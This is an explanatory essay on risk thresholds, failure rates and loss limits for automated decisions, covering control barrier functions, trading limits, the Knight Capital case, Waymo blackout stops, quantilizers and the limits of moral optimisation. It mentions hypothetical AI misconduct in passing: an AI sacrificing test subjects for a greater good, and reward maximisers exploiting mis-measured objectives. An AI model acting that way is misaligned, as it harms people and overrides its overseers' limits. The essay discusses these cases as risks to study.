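# Risk thresholds and acceptable failure rates for high-stakes automated decisions

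## What is a risk threshold, and what are the two design targets?

A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which an operator may not use a system, or must change it first. Aviation and nuclear power regulators have used such thresholds for decades. Automated systems now drive cars, read medical scans, grant loans and place trades, and all of them sometimes fail, so the people responsible for them must decide how much failure to accept. Their answer depends partly on what they want from the system. One design target is to keep the system stable and its losses within a set limit. The other is to have it bring about the morally best outcome. The two targets often lead to the same design, but not always.

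### Harm, failure and risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from engineering standards. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for standards writers from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Severity is how bad the harm is, which can range from a bruise to a death, or from a loss of ten dollars to a loss of ten million. Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official list of terms in the European Union's AI Act, defines risk in almost the same way.

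A failure does not always lead to harm. ISO/IEC split the probability of harm into three parts: people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. An imaginary delivery robot meets 1,000 pedestrians a day and fails to detect one in 10,000 of them. Nine out of ten undetected pedestrians step aside in time, so the robot fails about once every ten days and hits someone about once every hundred days. Its designers can lower the risk by choosing quieter streets, fitting better sensors, or making the robot slower and louder so that more people get out of the way. A slower robot also does less harm when it hits someone.

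The failure rate is how often a system fails per decision, hour, mile or year. Electropedia's *failure rate* (2017), an entry in an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, has the exact version. If T is the moment of failure, the rate at time t is

λ(t) = lim (Δt → 0) P(t < T ≤ t + Δt | T > t) / Δt

In words, it is the probability that a system still working at time t will fail in the next short interval, divided by the length of that interval. Distance or the number of operating cycles can replace time where they matter more. In practice, people often use the term for the mean rate over a longer period.

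A failure rate can't be interpreted without its unit and the volume of use. At one failure per 100,000 decisions, a system that makes 10 million decisions a year would fail 100 times a year on average, while a hospital that uses it for 20,000 scans a year would see one failure in five years. The failure rate per hour also depends on how many decisions the system makes each hour. At the same rate per decision, driving software that makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, would fail about every three hours, while a loan system that handles 40 applications an hour would fail about every 2,500 hours.

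A mean rate also does not show when failures happen or how large they are. A hundred failures a year could be spread out at about two a week or all happen in one afternoon after a bad software update. A trading program that loses $1,000 a hundred times a year has the same average annual loss, $100,000, as one that loses $1 million once in ten years. A small firm could survive the first program's losses but go bankrupt from the second's. The $1 million loss is a tail loss, meaning one that is rare and very large.

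Safety measures reduce risk but don't eliminate it, and the risk that remains is called residual risk. ISO/IEC describe a repeated process of identifying the users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, identifying the hazards, estimating and evaluating the risk, and reducing it until it is tolerable. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. This level can therefore change, and ISO/IEC recommend reviewing it when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable.

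### Three meanings of "threshold"

Safety engineers, statisticians and AI developers all use the word "threshold", and they use it for different things.

A risk threshold limits the risk of a whole system. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats it as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. In its example from US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, a threshold might cap the rise in the probability that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage.

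A threshold may consist of one pair of values for likelihood and severity, or several pairs. With several pairs, a regulator can draw a line on a chart of deaths against frequency, and tolerate accidents that kill one person more often than those that kills a hundred. This line can limit rare, very large losses that a limit on the average loss may allow. A threshold also has to be usable. As a test of this, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a given model crosses the threshold.

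The acceptable failure rate depends on the risk threshold, the severity of a failure and the number of decisions. Suppose a lender will accept losses of up to $1 million a year from wrong automated decisions, and a failure costs $5,000 on average. The lender can accept 200 failures a year, which is one in 50,000 if the system makes 10 million decisions. A system that fails once in 100,000 decisions meets this target. If volume grows to 30 million decisions a year, the same system fails 300 times and costs the lender $1.5 million, which exceeds the threshold.

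A cutoff score, by contrast, applies to a single decision. A model that reads scans might give each one a score between 0 and 1, and the hospital chooses the score above which a doctor must take a second look. If 100 of 10,000 scans show cancer, the model might miss 20 cancers and flag 200 healthy people with a cutoff of 0.5, but miss 5 and flag 1,000 with a cutoff of 0.2. Each missed cancer is a false negative, a failure to act when action was needed, and each needless flag is a false positive, an action that was not needed. The cutoff is a setting of the model, not a level of risk. If the hospital has also set a risk threshold of ten missed cancers per 10,000 scans, only 0.2 meets it of these two cutoffs.

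AI developers mostly use "threshold" to mean a point that triggers safety measures. A capability threshold sets that point at a level of AI ability, which stands in for a direct measure of risk. A typical example is the ability to give working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, what resources they have and how well society has prepared. However, a developer can test what a model can do far more easily than anyone can estimate the probability of an attack. Capability thresholds are the most common kind in frontier developers' safety frameworks, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*.

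A cruder trigger is the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and Koessler and colleagues regard such figures as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to build or release a model.

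The labels sometimes get mixed up. Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 safety framework used the name "risk thresholds" for levels defined by what the company's models could do. A reader who took the name literally would have thought OpenAI had stated how much harm it would accept, when it had stated which model abilities would make it act.

### Two targets for the designer

With a bounded-loss target, the designer aims to keep a system within a stable range of states and its losses below a limit set in advance. Any behaviour within that limit is acceptable, even if it does little good. Control engineers and financial regulators have formal versions of this idea, such as the chance constraint, which requires the probability of a loss above a given size to stay below a given number.

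A good-outcome target is to choose, in each case, the action with the morally best expected result. The system or its programmer has to compare the available actions by some moral standard, and a harmful action can be the right one if every alternative is worse.

The philosopher William D'Alessandro (2024) draws a similar line between safe AI and morally aligned AI in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, with an example of each without the other. A dishonest and abusive chatbot is morally unacceptable but safe if it can talk only to a few researchers who know better than to mind its insults. An AI that sacrifices many human test subjects because it expects a greater good to result may conform perfectly to a moral theory, but it is plainly unsafe. D'Alessandro counts an AI as safe if it does not "unduly" harm or endanger people, and he leaves open how much harm is undue. A bounded-loss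 target must put a figure on this, and the figure cannot be zero. *Safe AI and moral AI*, a forum version of the same argument, explains that virtually every act has some probability of causing serious harm, so a system under a limit of zero could do nothing.

A power cut in San Francisco shows how the two targets can conflict. In December 2025 it hit nearly a third of the city, where Waymo runs driverless taxis, and put out traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before going on. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo later paused the service and had the cars pull over and park.

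If the designer has a bounded-loss target and counts only collisions as losses, the confirmation check is a good rule. An unsure car waits, and being stopped is its safe state, the condition a system falls back to when it cannot continue. A designer with a good-outcome target would also weigh the harm to people stuck behind the car, and would have it cross without confirmation once the expected harm of waiting exceeded the expected harm of crossing. The two designs behave almost alike on a normal day but differ in a blackout, when hundreds of drivers and perhaps an ambulance are in the queue. Waymo says it introduced the checks out of caution early in its deployment and is now giving the cars information about outages so that they can cross more decisively. Its account has no figures for how long the cars waited or how many people, if any, were harmed.

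The harm to other people has drawn in the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Its 2026 public call to action, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, reports a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency services. Some had blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters. Others had driven into active emergency scenes or failed to recognise flares and traffic cones, which are plain errors that both designers would want to remove. The blocked ambulance is a harder case because a car can block one by doing exactly what a cautious rule requires.

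Arguably, the designer with the bounded-loss target should have counted delays to ambulances as losses. That would bring the two designs closer together, but they would still differ in two cases. The first is when harm stays under the limit, because a bounded-loss target gives no reason to prefer the better of two permitted actions. The second is when the best available action breaks the limit. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), a work on software agents that learn and rank moral reasons, covers the second case, in which an action may be morally required and still not count as safe. This kind of agent can serve either design target. The safety constraints hold if its teachers rank them highest, but the agent will override some of them if another reason is ranked higher.

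### What "safety" covers

People who work towards a bounded-loss target usually say they are making a system safe, but writers disagree about what "safe" means. In safety engineering it means free from unacceptable risk of harm, so a safe product still has residual risk. ISO/IEC consider it a misunderstanding to read "safe" as protected from all hazards. They advise standards writers to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they add nothing and to name the purpose instead, as in "protective helmet" for "safety helmet".

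Much writing on AI uses the word more broadly. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from the engineering meaning, which focuses on harm to health, property and the environment. They trace how it has expanded to include new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder harms, such as damage to a user's emotional wellbeing. They do not judge whether the change is progress overall. A broader meaning leads developers to look for more kinds of harm and to specify which ones they have dealt with, but it has also fed disputes among researchers over the field's purpose.

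Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, including bias and loss of privacy, should count as AI safety. They reject two narrower definitions, one mainly limited to catastrophes from future systems and one limited to work using the methods of safety engineering. Their main practical reason is that a narrow definition can keep useful research, and the people who do it, out of decisions about funding and policy. Their definition still excludes research on how AI might help people flourish, so a good-outcome target goes beyond safety under all of these definitions.

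The definition of a safety failure affects whether a system passes its threshold. A lending model might wrongly refuse ten applicants in every 100,000 because of their ethnic group. The refusals injure nobody and damage no property, so an engineer who uses the traditional list of harms may call the model unjust but record no safety failure. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is broader. It includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and serious damage to property. The model's failure rate from these refusals is zero under the traditional list, but one in 10,000 decisions if breaches of rights count.

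## What does stability with bounded losses demand of a system?

Designers have to turn a bounded-loss target into conditions that software can check while the system runs. Control engineers, who design the software that steers robots and aircraft, define a set of safe states and a rule that keeps the system within that set. This works when the system can always avoid the danger by acting in time. A trading firm will have some losses whatever it does, so it has to limit their size, average or probability instead.

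### Keeping a system inside a safe set

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, distinguish safety, which means that bad things do not happen, from liveness, which means that good things eventually happen. They trace the idea of safety to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs. They treat stability in the strict sense, where a system settles at a chosen point, as an example of liveness. They treat safety as never leaving a given set of states, where a state describes the system at one moment, for example by a car's position and speed. A bounded-loss target is mostly about safety in this sense.

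Engineers prove stability with a Lyapunov function, V, which is zero at the chosen point and positive everywhere else. They can steer the system to that point if, in every state x, some control input u satisfies

V̇(x, u) ≤ −γ(V(x))

Here V̇ is the rate at which V changes, and γ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. V must therefore keep falling towards zero. For a drone that should hover at a fixed point, V can be the square of its distance from that point. If the drone flies back at one metre per second for every metre of distance, V falls at a rate of 2V, and the distance halves about every 0.7 seconds.

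A Lyapunov function can also keep the drone away from walls, but it is needlessly strict. V may never rise, so a drone that has come within three metres of its point may not drift back out to four, even if the nearest wall is 50 metres away. Ames and colleagues use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside, so it measures how much margin is left. The system can stay safe if, in every state, some input satisfies

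ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is another increasing function that is zero at zero. The margin may shrink, but only slowly when little of it is left, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. The mathematician Nagumo had already found the condition for the edge in the 1940s. Extending it to the whole set makes the controller slow the system down before it gets there.

Suppose a warehouse vehicle must stay at least 2 metres from a wall and can change its speed instantly. Then h is the distance in metres minus 2. With α(h) = 0.5h, the vehicle may approach the wall at up to 5 metres per second when it is 12 metres away, 2 at 6 metres, 1 at 4 metres and 0 at 2 metres.

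Computers act in steps, and *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) has a version of the condition for this:

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(xₜ)

The constant η, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that the system may use up in one step. At η = 0.1, a margin of 10 metres may fall to 9 and then to 8.1. At η = 0 the margin must not fall at all, and at η = 1 the next state only has to be inside the set.

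Designers can add a barrier function to a controller that someone built for another purpose. At each moment the software takes the input k(x) that the original controller proposes, and finds the closest input that meets the barrier condition:

minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

If the warehouse vehicle's navigation software proposes 3 metres per second at 12 metres from the wall, this filter changes nothing. At 6 metres, it cuts the speed to 2 metres per second. The filter works the same way whether the vehicle carries medicine or rubbish, so it doesn't need a measure of how much good the trip does.

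The guarantee holds only if the model of the system is right. For example, a model of a car has to account for the time its brakes take. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so at 30 metres from a wall it is undamaged but can no longer avoid a crash. A function that measures only distance would classify this state as safe. The designer has to subtract the stopping distance from the margin, so that the system can remain in the safe set from every state in it.

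Sensors are also imperfect, so a system may have only a rough estimate of its own state. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) starts from almost the same condition and looks for ways to make it robust to this uncertainty. Noise and modelling errors can still push a system out of the safe set. Ames and colleagues point out that the barrier condition then drives it back, because h is negative outside the set and the condition therefore requires the margin to grow. This can correct the path of a vehicle that has come ten centimetres too close to a wall, but it can't undo a collision.

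### Four ways to limit a loss

Many losses depend on chance, so no controller is guaranteed to avoid them all. Suppose a trading program loses nothing on 98.9% of days, $10,000 on 1% of days and $1 million on 0.1% of days. The firm that runs it can limit the daily loss, L, in four ways.

An absolute cap requires L ≤ m for some maximum m, without exception. The program fails a cap of 100 because it can lose 1,000. The firm could halt trading automatically once the day's loss reaches 100, but this works only if losses build up gradually and the halt takes effect fast enough.

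A limit on expected loss restricts the average. Here the average is 0.01 × 10 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.1, so the program would pass a limit of 2. For systems that make a series of decisions, researchers use a constrained Markov decision process. In this model an agent observes the state, chooses an action, receives a reward r and incurs a cost c. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, plus chance. The agent has to

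maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where s is the state, a the action and d the limit on the total expected cost. Algorithms often solve this by putting a price on each unit of cost and subtracting it from the reward. They raise the price while the expected cost is above the limit and lower it while it is below. Conformal risk control, a statistical method for choosing a model's settings from data, also limits an expected loss.

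An agent can meet such a limit while still risking the large loss. Suppose the trading program earns 5 on each day it trades, before losses, and the firm limits expected loss to 0.55 a day. The best policy is to trade on a randomly chosen half of the days, which earns an average of 2.5 a day before losses and loses an average of 0.55. A loss of 1,000 is still possible on any day the program trades.

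The firm could also set a chance constraint, P(L > ℓ) ≤ ε. With ℓ = 10 and ε = 0.01, the program passes because it loses more than 10 on only 0.1% of days. Banks often express this limit as a value at risk. The 99% value at risk is the smallest ℓ such that the loss is at most ℓ with at least 99% probability. The program loses nothing on 98.9% of days, just under 99%, so its value at risk is 10.

Conditional value at risk is the average of the worst cases, in this example the worst 1% of days. These consist of the 0.1% of days with a loss of 1,000 and another 0.9% with a loss of 10, so the average is

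(0.001 × 1,000 + 0.009 × 10) / 0.01 = 109

The table shows how the measures change if the worst loss grows tenfold, or if an automatic stop at 100 works perfectly.

| Daily loss, in thousands of dollars | Original program | Worst loss of 10,000 | Perfect stop at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loss | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Expected loss | 1.1 | 10.1 | 0.2 |
| 99% value at risk | 10 | 10 | 10 |
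| 99% conditional value at risk | 109 | 1,009 | 19 |

The value at risk is 10 in all three cases because it does not depend on how bad the worst 0.1% of days are. A firm that relies only on a chance constraint could therefore pass its own test while running a program that will eventually bankrupt it.

A chance constraint can also mislead a firm that applies it to each part of its business separately. Suppose two independent trading desks each have a 0.9% chance of losing 1,000 on a given day. Each desk has a 99% value at risk of zero. But the chance that at least one desk loses money is about 1.8%, so their combined value at risk is 1,000. The conditional value at risk is 900 for each desk and about 1,008 for both together. A firm's conditional value at risk is never more than the sum of its desks' figures.

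Conditional value at risk is hard to estimate because it depends on events so rare that the firm may have no record of them. Over 1,000 days of trading, the program has a 37% chance of never losing 1,000 in a day. An analyst whose records contain no such loss would estimate the conditional value at risk at about 10 instead of 109.

Like a failure rate, the chance of a loss depends on the period it covers. The program's chance of losing 1,000 is 0.1% on any one day but about 22% over a year of 250 trading days.

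### Limits in financial markets

Stock market regulators require several kinds of automatic limits. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange. According to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), their controls must be reasonably designed to limit the firm's financial exposure and to block orders that exceed the firm's preset credit or capital thresholds. The controls must also reject apparent duplicates and orders of an abnormal price or size.

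The rule does not set the thresholds. SEC staff leave the dollar amount to the firm's "reasonable business judgment" in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), but the firm should be ready to show why it chose the figure and how the figure limits its exposure. The firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. If any electronic system helps execute a trade, the pre-trade checks must also be automatic.

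The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR, the online edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations. The SEC proposed rescinding some other trading rules in June 2026, but the law firm Morrison Foerster expects this to lead only to conforming amendments to Rule 15c3-5 (*SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation*, 2026).

On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had a limit but nothing that enforced it automatically. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter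 in 2005 without retesting the function. When the market opened, the server kept sending orders for trades that were already complete.

While trying to fill 212 small customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

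The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million position limit, but no automatic control stopped new orders when the account exceeded it. Knight relied on staff to watch a screen that did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. At that morning's average pace, Knight's total position would have passed $2 million in about a second, so even an alert employee with a perfect screen could not have enforced the limit.

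Knight also had a chance to find the fault before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

Circuit breakers apply to the whole market instead of a single firm. The New York Stock Exchange's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) describes three levels, based on how far the S&P 500 share index has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for at least 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time halts it for the rest of the day. These halts were still in the rules in April 2026, when the exchange's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker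 Mechanism* (2026) announced that month's industry-wide test.

Regulators arrived at these levels by trial and error. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) recounts that the first version, from 1988, halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell by 250 or 400 points. Regulators later raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, but share prices had risen so much that a fall of only 4.5% set off the first halt in October 1997. They then switched to percentages, starting at 10%. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the market fell 9% and recovered without reaching the trigger. The SEC approved the present levels in 2012.

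The 7% circuit-breaker trigger halted trading four times in March 2020. The exchange concluded that the halts had calmed the market without harming it. The SEC agreed that they had worked as designed and did not appear to do harm, but found the evidence on calming "not conclusive". Four halts within ten days of the same crisis are too little evidence to settle the question. Circuit breakers also don't cap investors' losses, since prices can keep falling when trading resumes.

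Longer trading hours require new price limits. Five US exchanges are due to start trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, on 6 December 2026, according to Mint's *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, and more*. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. that generally extend 20% above and below recent prices. Trading venues must have procedures to prevent trades outside the bands. For a share that closed at $1 or more, the band extends at least $3 each way, so a $5 share could fall to $2. Reaching a band does not pause trading automatically, but the exchange that lists a share can halt trading in it for the rest of the night. The exchanges will use data from these sessions to propose permanent rules.

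### Agents that aim for enough

A system can stay within all its limits and still pursue the largest reward they allow. If the designer has measured the reward or the loss badly, maximizing the reward tends to lead the system to the actions where the error is greatest. Some AI safety researchers therefore work on agents that aim for a sufficient result instead of the maximum.

An aspiration-based agent has a target for the expected total of some quantity, such as the number of boxes it orders for a warehouse. It uses a model of the world to work out the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve, and the target has to lie between them. In each state it picks one action that would give too little on average and one that would give too much, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target. It then adjusts the target for the new state and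 repeats. If the model is correct, the expected total equals the original target.

Meeting a target on average does not guarantee a sensible result. An agent with an average target of 100 boxes could order 90 or 110 with equal probability, but it could also order nothing 99% of the time and 10,000 boxes 1% of the time. The designer needs further criteria to rule out the huge order, such as low variance or little change to the environment. The designer can add these and still meet the target because usually many policies reach it exactly, whereas only one or a few achieve the maximum. A rule to order at least 100 boxes would be weaker, since an agent that orders as many boxes as possible also satisfies it.

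A quantilizer takes a different approach. It starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as the orders that human traders usually place. It ranks these actions by expected reward, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and picks from that at random. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before, so for any loss that cannot be negative,

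E[L | quantilizer] ≤ E[L | base] / q

If the human traders have an expected loss of 1.1 and q is 0.1, the quantilizer's expected loss is at most 11. This bound holds even if the designer has not defined the loss, which is an advantage over the other methods. However, a smaller q weakens the bound. At q = 0.001 it is 1,100, which is no help if the traders never lose more than 1,000. The bound also weakens when the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately. With q = 0.1 and three steps, the loss could increase by a factor of 1,000 instead of 10.

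### Weak points of the target

With most of these methods, someone must still decide what counts as a loss. A dollar limit on Knight's positions would have protected Knight, but it would not have counted anyone else's losses. On the morning of the failure, Knight made more than half of all trades in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones. The SEC adopted its rule partly to protect other participants and the financial system, but the rule's thresholds measure the exposure of a single firm or customer and protect others only indirectly, by stopping faulty orders early.

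A system that does nothing can also meet the target. A program that never trades has zero loss on all four measures, and a parked vehicle can stay in its safe set forever. Designers therefore have to add a goal. Ames and colleagues combine a barrier function for safety with a Lyapunov function for the goal in one optimisation. When the two conflict, the usual design lets the system fall behind on the goal but not break the barrier condition. In a constrained Markov decision process, the reward supplies the goal. The goal need not be moral, since profit or punctual delivery is enough to make the system act.

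Inaction can also cause harm that the chosen definition of loss leaves out, as when Waymo's waiting cars added to congestion in San Francisco. Similarly, an investor who urgently needs cash cannot sell shares during a trading halt.

Stopping a car can also be dangerous. European rules require an automated car to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when it can't continue its journey. The manoeuvre brings the car to a standstill, known as a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that this condition is only the least risky state available at that moment and is not necessarily safe. They list nearly 30 possible reasons for the manoeuvre, including a sensor fault, a lost radio connection, sudden ice and fog. A car that loses its sensors on a road without a hard shoulder may have to stop in a live lane, where other vehicles can hit it or it may block an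 ambulance.

The risk from such stops depends on how often they happen, how dangerous the car's position is and how quickly someone clears it. Suppose a fleet's cars stop in live lanes a total of 50 times a year, for 12 minutes each time. They then obstruct traffic for 600 minutes a year. The operator could halve that time by making the cars stop half as often or by clearing them in six minutes.

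Returning a stopped car to traffic can be difficult. Under EU rules, it may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed requirements for what should happen next, either in the regulations they reviewed or in the main safety standards. A remote operator may have to understand the fault and the traffic from incomplete data, decide whether the car is fit to drive and guide it back into moving traffic. The operator may also be responsible for several vehicles. Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely, at least until operators gain experience.

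A halted trading program may not be in a safe state either. When Knight stopped sending orders, it still held its unwanted positions, and its loss depended on the prices at which it could close them. Before that, its staff had tried another common fallback, returning to the previous version of the software. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the faulty old function on those servers too. An automatic stop at $2 million would have left Knight with a position small enough to close at little cost while its engineers looked for the fault.

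## What does optimising for morally good outcomes demand of a system?

A system with a bounded-loss target only has to tell permitted actions from forbidden ones. With a good-outcome target, it has to rank all the actions open to it. For each action a, it considers the possible outcomes o and then chooses

a* = arg maxₐ Σₒ P(o | a) V(o)

P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the system takes that action, V(o) is the outcome's moral value, and "arg max" picks the action with the largest sum. In the simplest version, the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of how well it turns out for each person i:

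V(o) = Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(o)

The system therefore needs a measure of value (u), a model of consequences (P) and a way to weigh people against each other (w).

A change in how the system measures benefit, what probabilities it estimates, or how much weight it gives each person can reverse its decision. Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed, and a program must choose between two patients. The bed would raise Anna's chance of survival from 60% to 90%, and she would then live for another 50 years. It would raise Ben's chance from 20% to 80%, and he would then live for another 10. If the program counts lives saved, Ben gets the bed, because it would save 0.6 lives on average if given to him and 0.3 if given to her. If it counts years of life, Anna gets the bed, because she would gain 15 years on average and he would gain 6. But if Anna's chance without the bed is really 80%, she would gain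 only 5 years, and Ben should get it. Even with the original estimates, Ben should get it if the program gives triple weight to the patient who is more likely to die untreated, because his 6 years would then count as 18.

Public bodies already use measures of this kind. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses the value of a statistical life, which it derives from what people will pay to avoid a risk. If people would pay $100 each to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the value is $10 million. Britain's National Health Service uses the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, which gives a year in poor health less weight than a year in good health.

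### Conditions for a morally aligned AI

D’Alessandro sets out what an AI would need in order to count as morally aligned. It must have a set of rules or heuristics that meets three conditions:

- Applicability: the rules can in principle evaluate any action in any real situation, and the AI can work out at least a roughly correct answer in a reasonable time.
- Guidance: the rules largely determine what the AI does.
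- Morality: the rules have a good claim to be called moral.

The applicability condition is demanding because an AI that can evaluate only some of its options may miss the best one. For example, if it can judge only two of its four options, one good and one bad, it could choose the good one, but one of the others might be much better. The guidance condition rules out an AI that gives morality a weight of 0.2 and efficient use of resources a weight of 0.8. The morality condition rules out an AI that values only the production of paperclips, but it allows rules that come from a popular moral theory, from imitation of people's everyday judgments or from the AI's own reasoning.

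These conditions are weaker than the good-outcome target. The rules can be duties and prohibitions instead of expected values, and they can belong to a theory that is popular but false. An AI could therefore meet all three conditions and still do the wrong thing.

Before people can trust an AI to do what is actually right, four things must hold. The rules must be correct, the training process must have given the AI those rules, the AI must apply them correctly to concrete cases, and it must approximate well when it cannot apply them directly. D’Alessandro points out that confidence in the AI cannot exceed confidence in all four together. He gives no figures, but if each has an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is

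0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

To be 90% confident overall, people would need to be about 97.4% confident in each.

The four are probably not independent. A company that trains its AI carefully is likely to test it carefully too, which would raise the joint figure. With 90% for each, the joint figure can be anywhere between 60% and 90%. The 34% left over in the independent case is not the chance that a given decision is wrong, since slightly wrong rules would agree with the right ones in most everyday cases.

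A bounded-loss target depends on a similar chain, because the definition of loss, the model of the system and the controls must all be right. Engineers can check the model and the controls against records of crashes or trading losses, but no measurement can show that a moral theory is correct. D'Alessandro gives this uncertainty as one reason for putting safety first when a catastrophe is possible.

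### Impossibility theorems

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that there may be no satisfactory moral ranking of outcomes for an AI to learn. He draws on population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Philosophers have listed conditions that each seem hard to reject, and proved that no complete ranking can meet them all.

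One of the simplest of these theorems comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Imagine a scale of wellbeing on which 90 is an excellent life and anything from 1 to 3 is a life barely worth living.

| World | Population | Compared with the world above | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 people at 90 | | |
| 2 | The same 1,000 at 91, plus 1 million at 1 | No worse | Making everyone better off and adding lives worth living does not make things worse |
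| 3 | 1,001,000 people at 2 | At least as good | Equality at a low level can make up for the losses of a few, if enough others gain |
| 4 | 1,001,000 people at 3 | Better | If two equal populations have the same size, the happier one is better |

World 4 must therefore be better than World 1. But Arrhenius's quality condition requires that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. If World 1 is such a population, it is at least as good as World 4, which is a contradiction. If 1,000 people are too few for the quality condition, or a million too few for the equality condition, larger numbers give the same result.

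Any objective function that ranks all four worlds must break one of the conditions. A program that adds up wellbeing scores World 4 at about 3 million and World 1 at 90,000, which breaks the quality condition. A program that averages wellbeing ranks World 2 far below World 1, although everyone from World 1 is better off in World 2 and the newcomers have lives worth living. Eckersley concludes that the theorems apply to any AI that maximises an objective function over such outcomes, including one that uses QALYs or the value of a statistical life.

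Eckersley argues that the theorem is relevant even to systems like the hospital program, which do not choose between worlds, because the aims behind it, such as raising total wellbeing, raising average wellbeing and avoiding suffering, already conflict in small decisions. He is thinking mainly of systems that allocate medical resources, assess defendants or control weapons, and he considers such dilemmas a distraction for driverless cars. His argument is only partly convincing, because the theorem compares populations of different sizes, while the program chooses between two people who already exist. For systems like this, the argument holds only if other goods, such as freedom and fairness, conflict in the same way. Researchers have proved some impossibility results about fairness, but Eckersley offers no general proof that these goods conflict.

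Eckersley also rejects three ways to keep a complete ranking. An AI could learn its objective from human feedback, but the result would still be a ranking, and the people giving feedback would face the same conflicts. A designer could fix an exchange rate between total and average wellbeing, but a rate that suits today's population might let the total far outweigh the average in a much larger one. Or the designer could give up one of the conditions. Some philosophers accept that World 4 is better than World 1, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build this view into an AI while people disagree so widely about it.

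His own remedy is to make the objective uncertain. The AI could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. In the example, it would have to leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because any three settle the fourth. Or it could give each comparison a probability, such as a 70% chance that one world is better than another. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each condition add up to at least 100%, and at least one must be 25% or more. For a cycle of n conditions, at least one must be 1/n or more.

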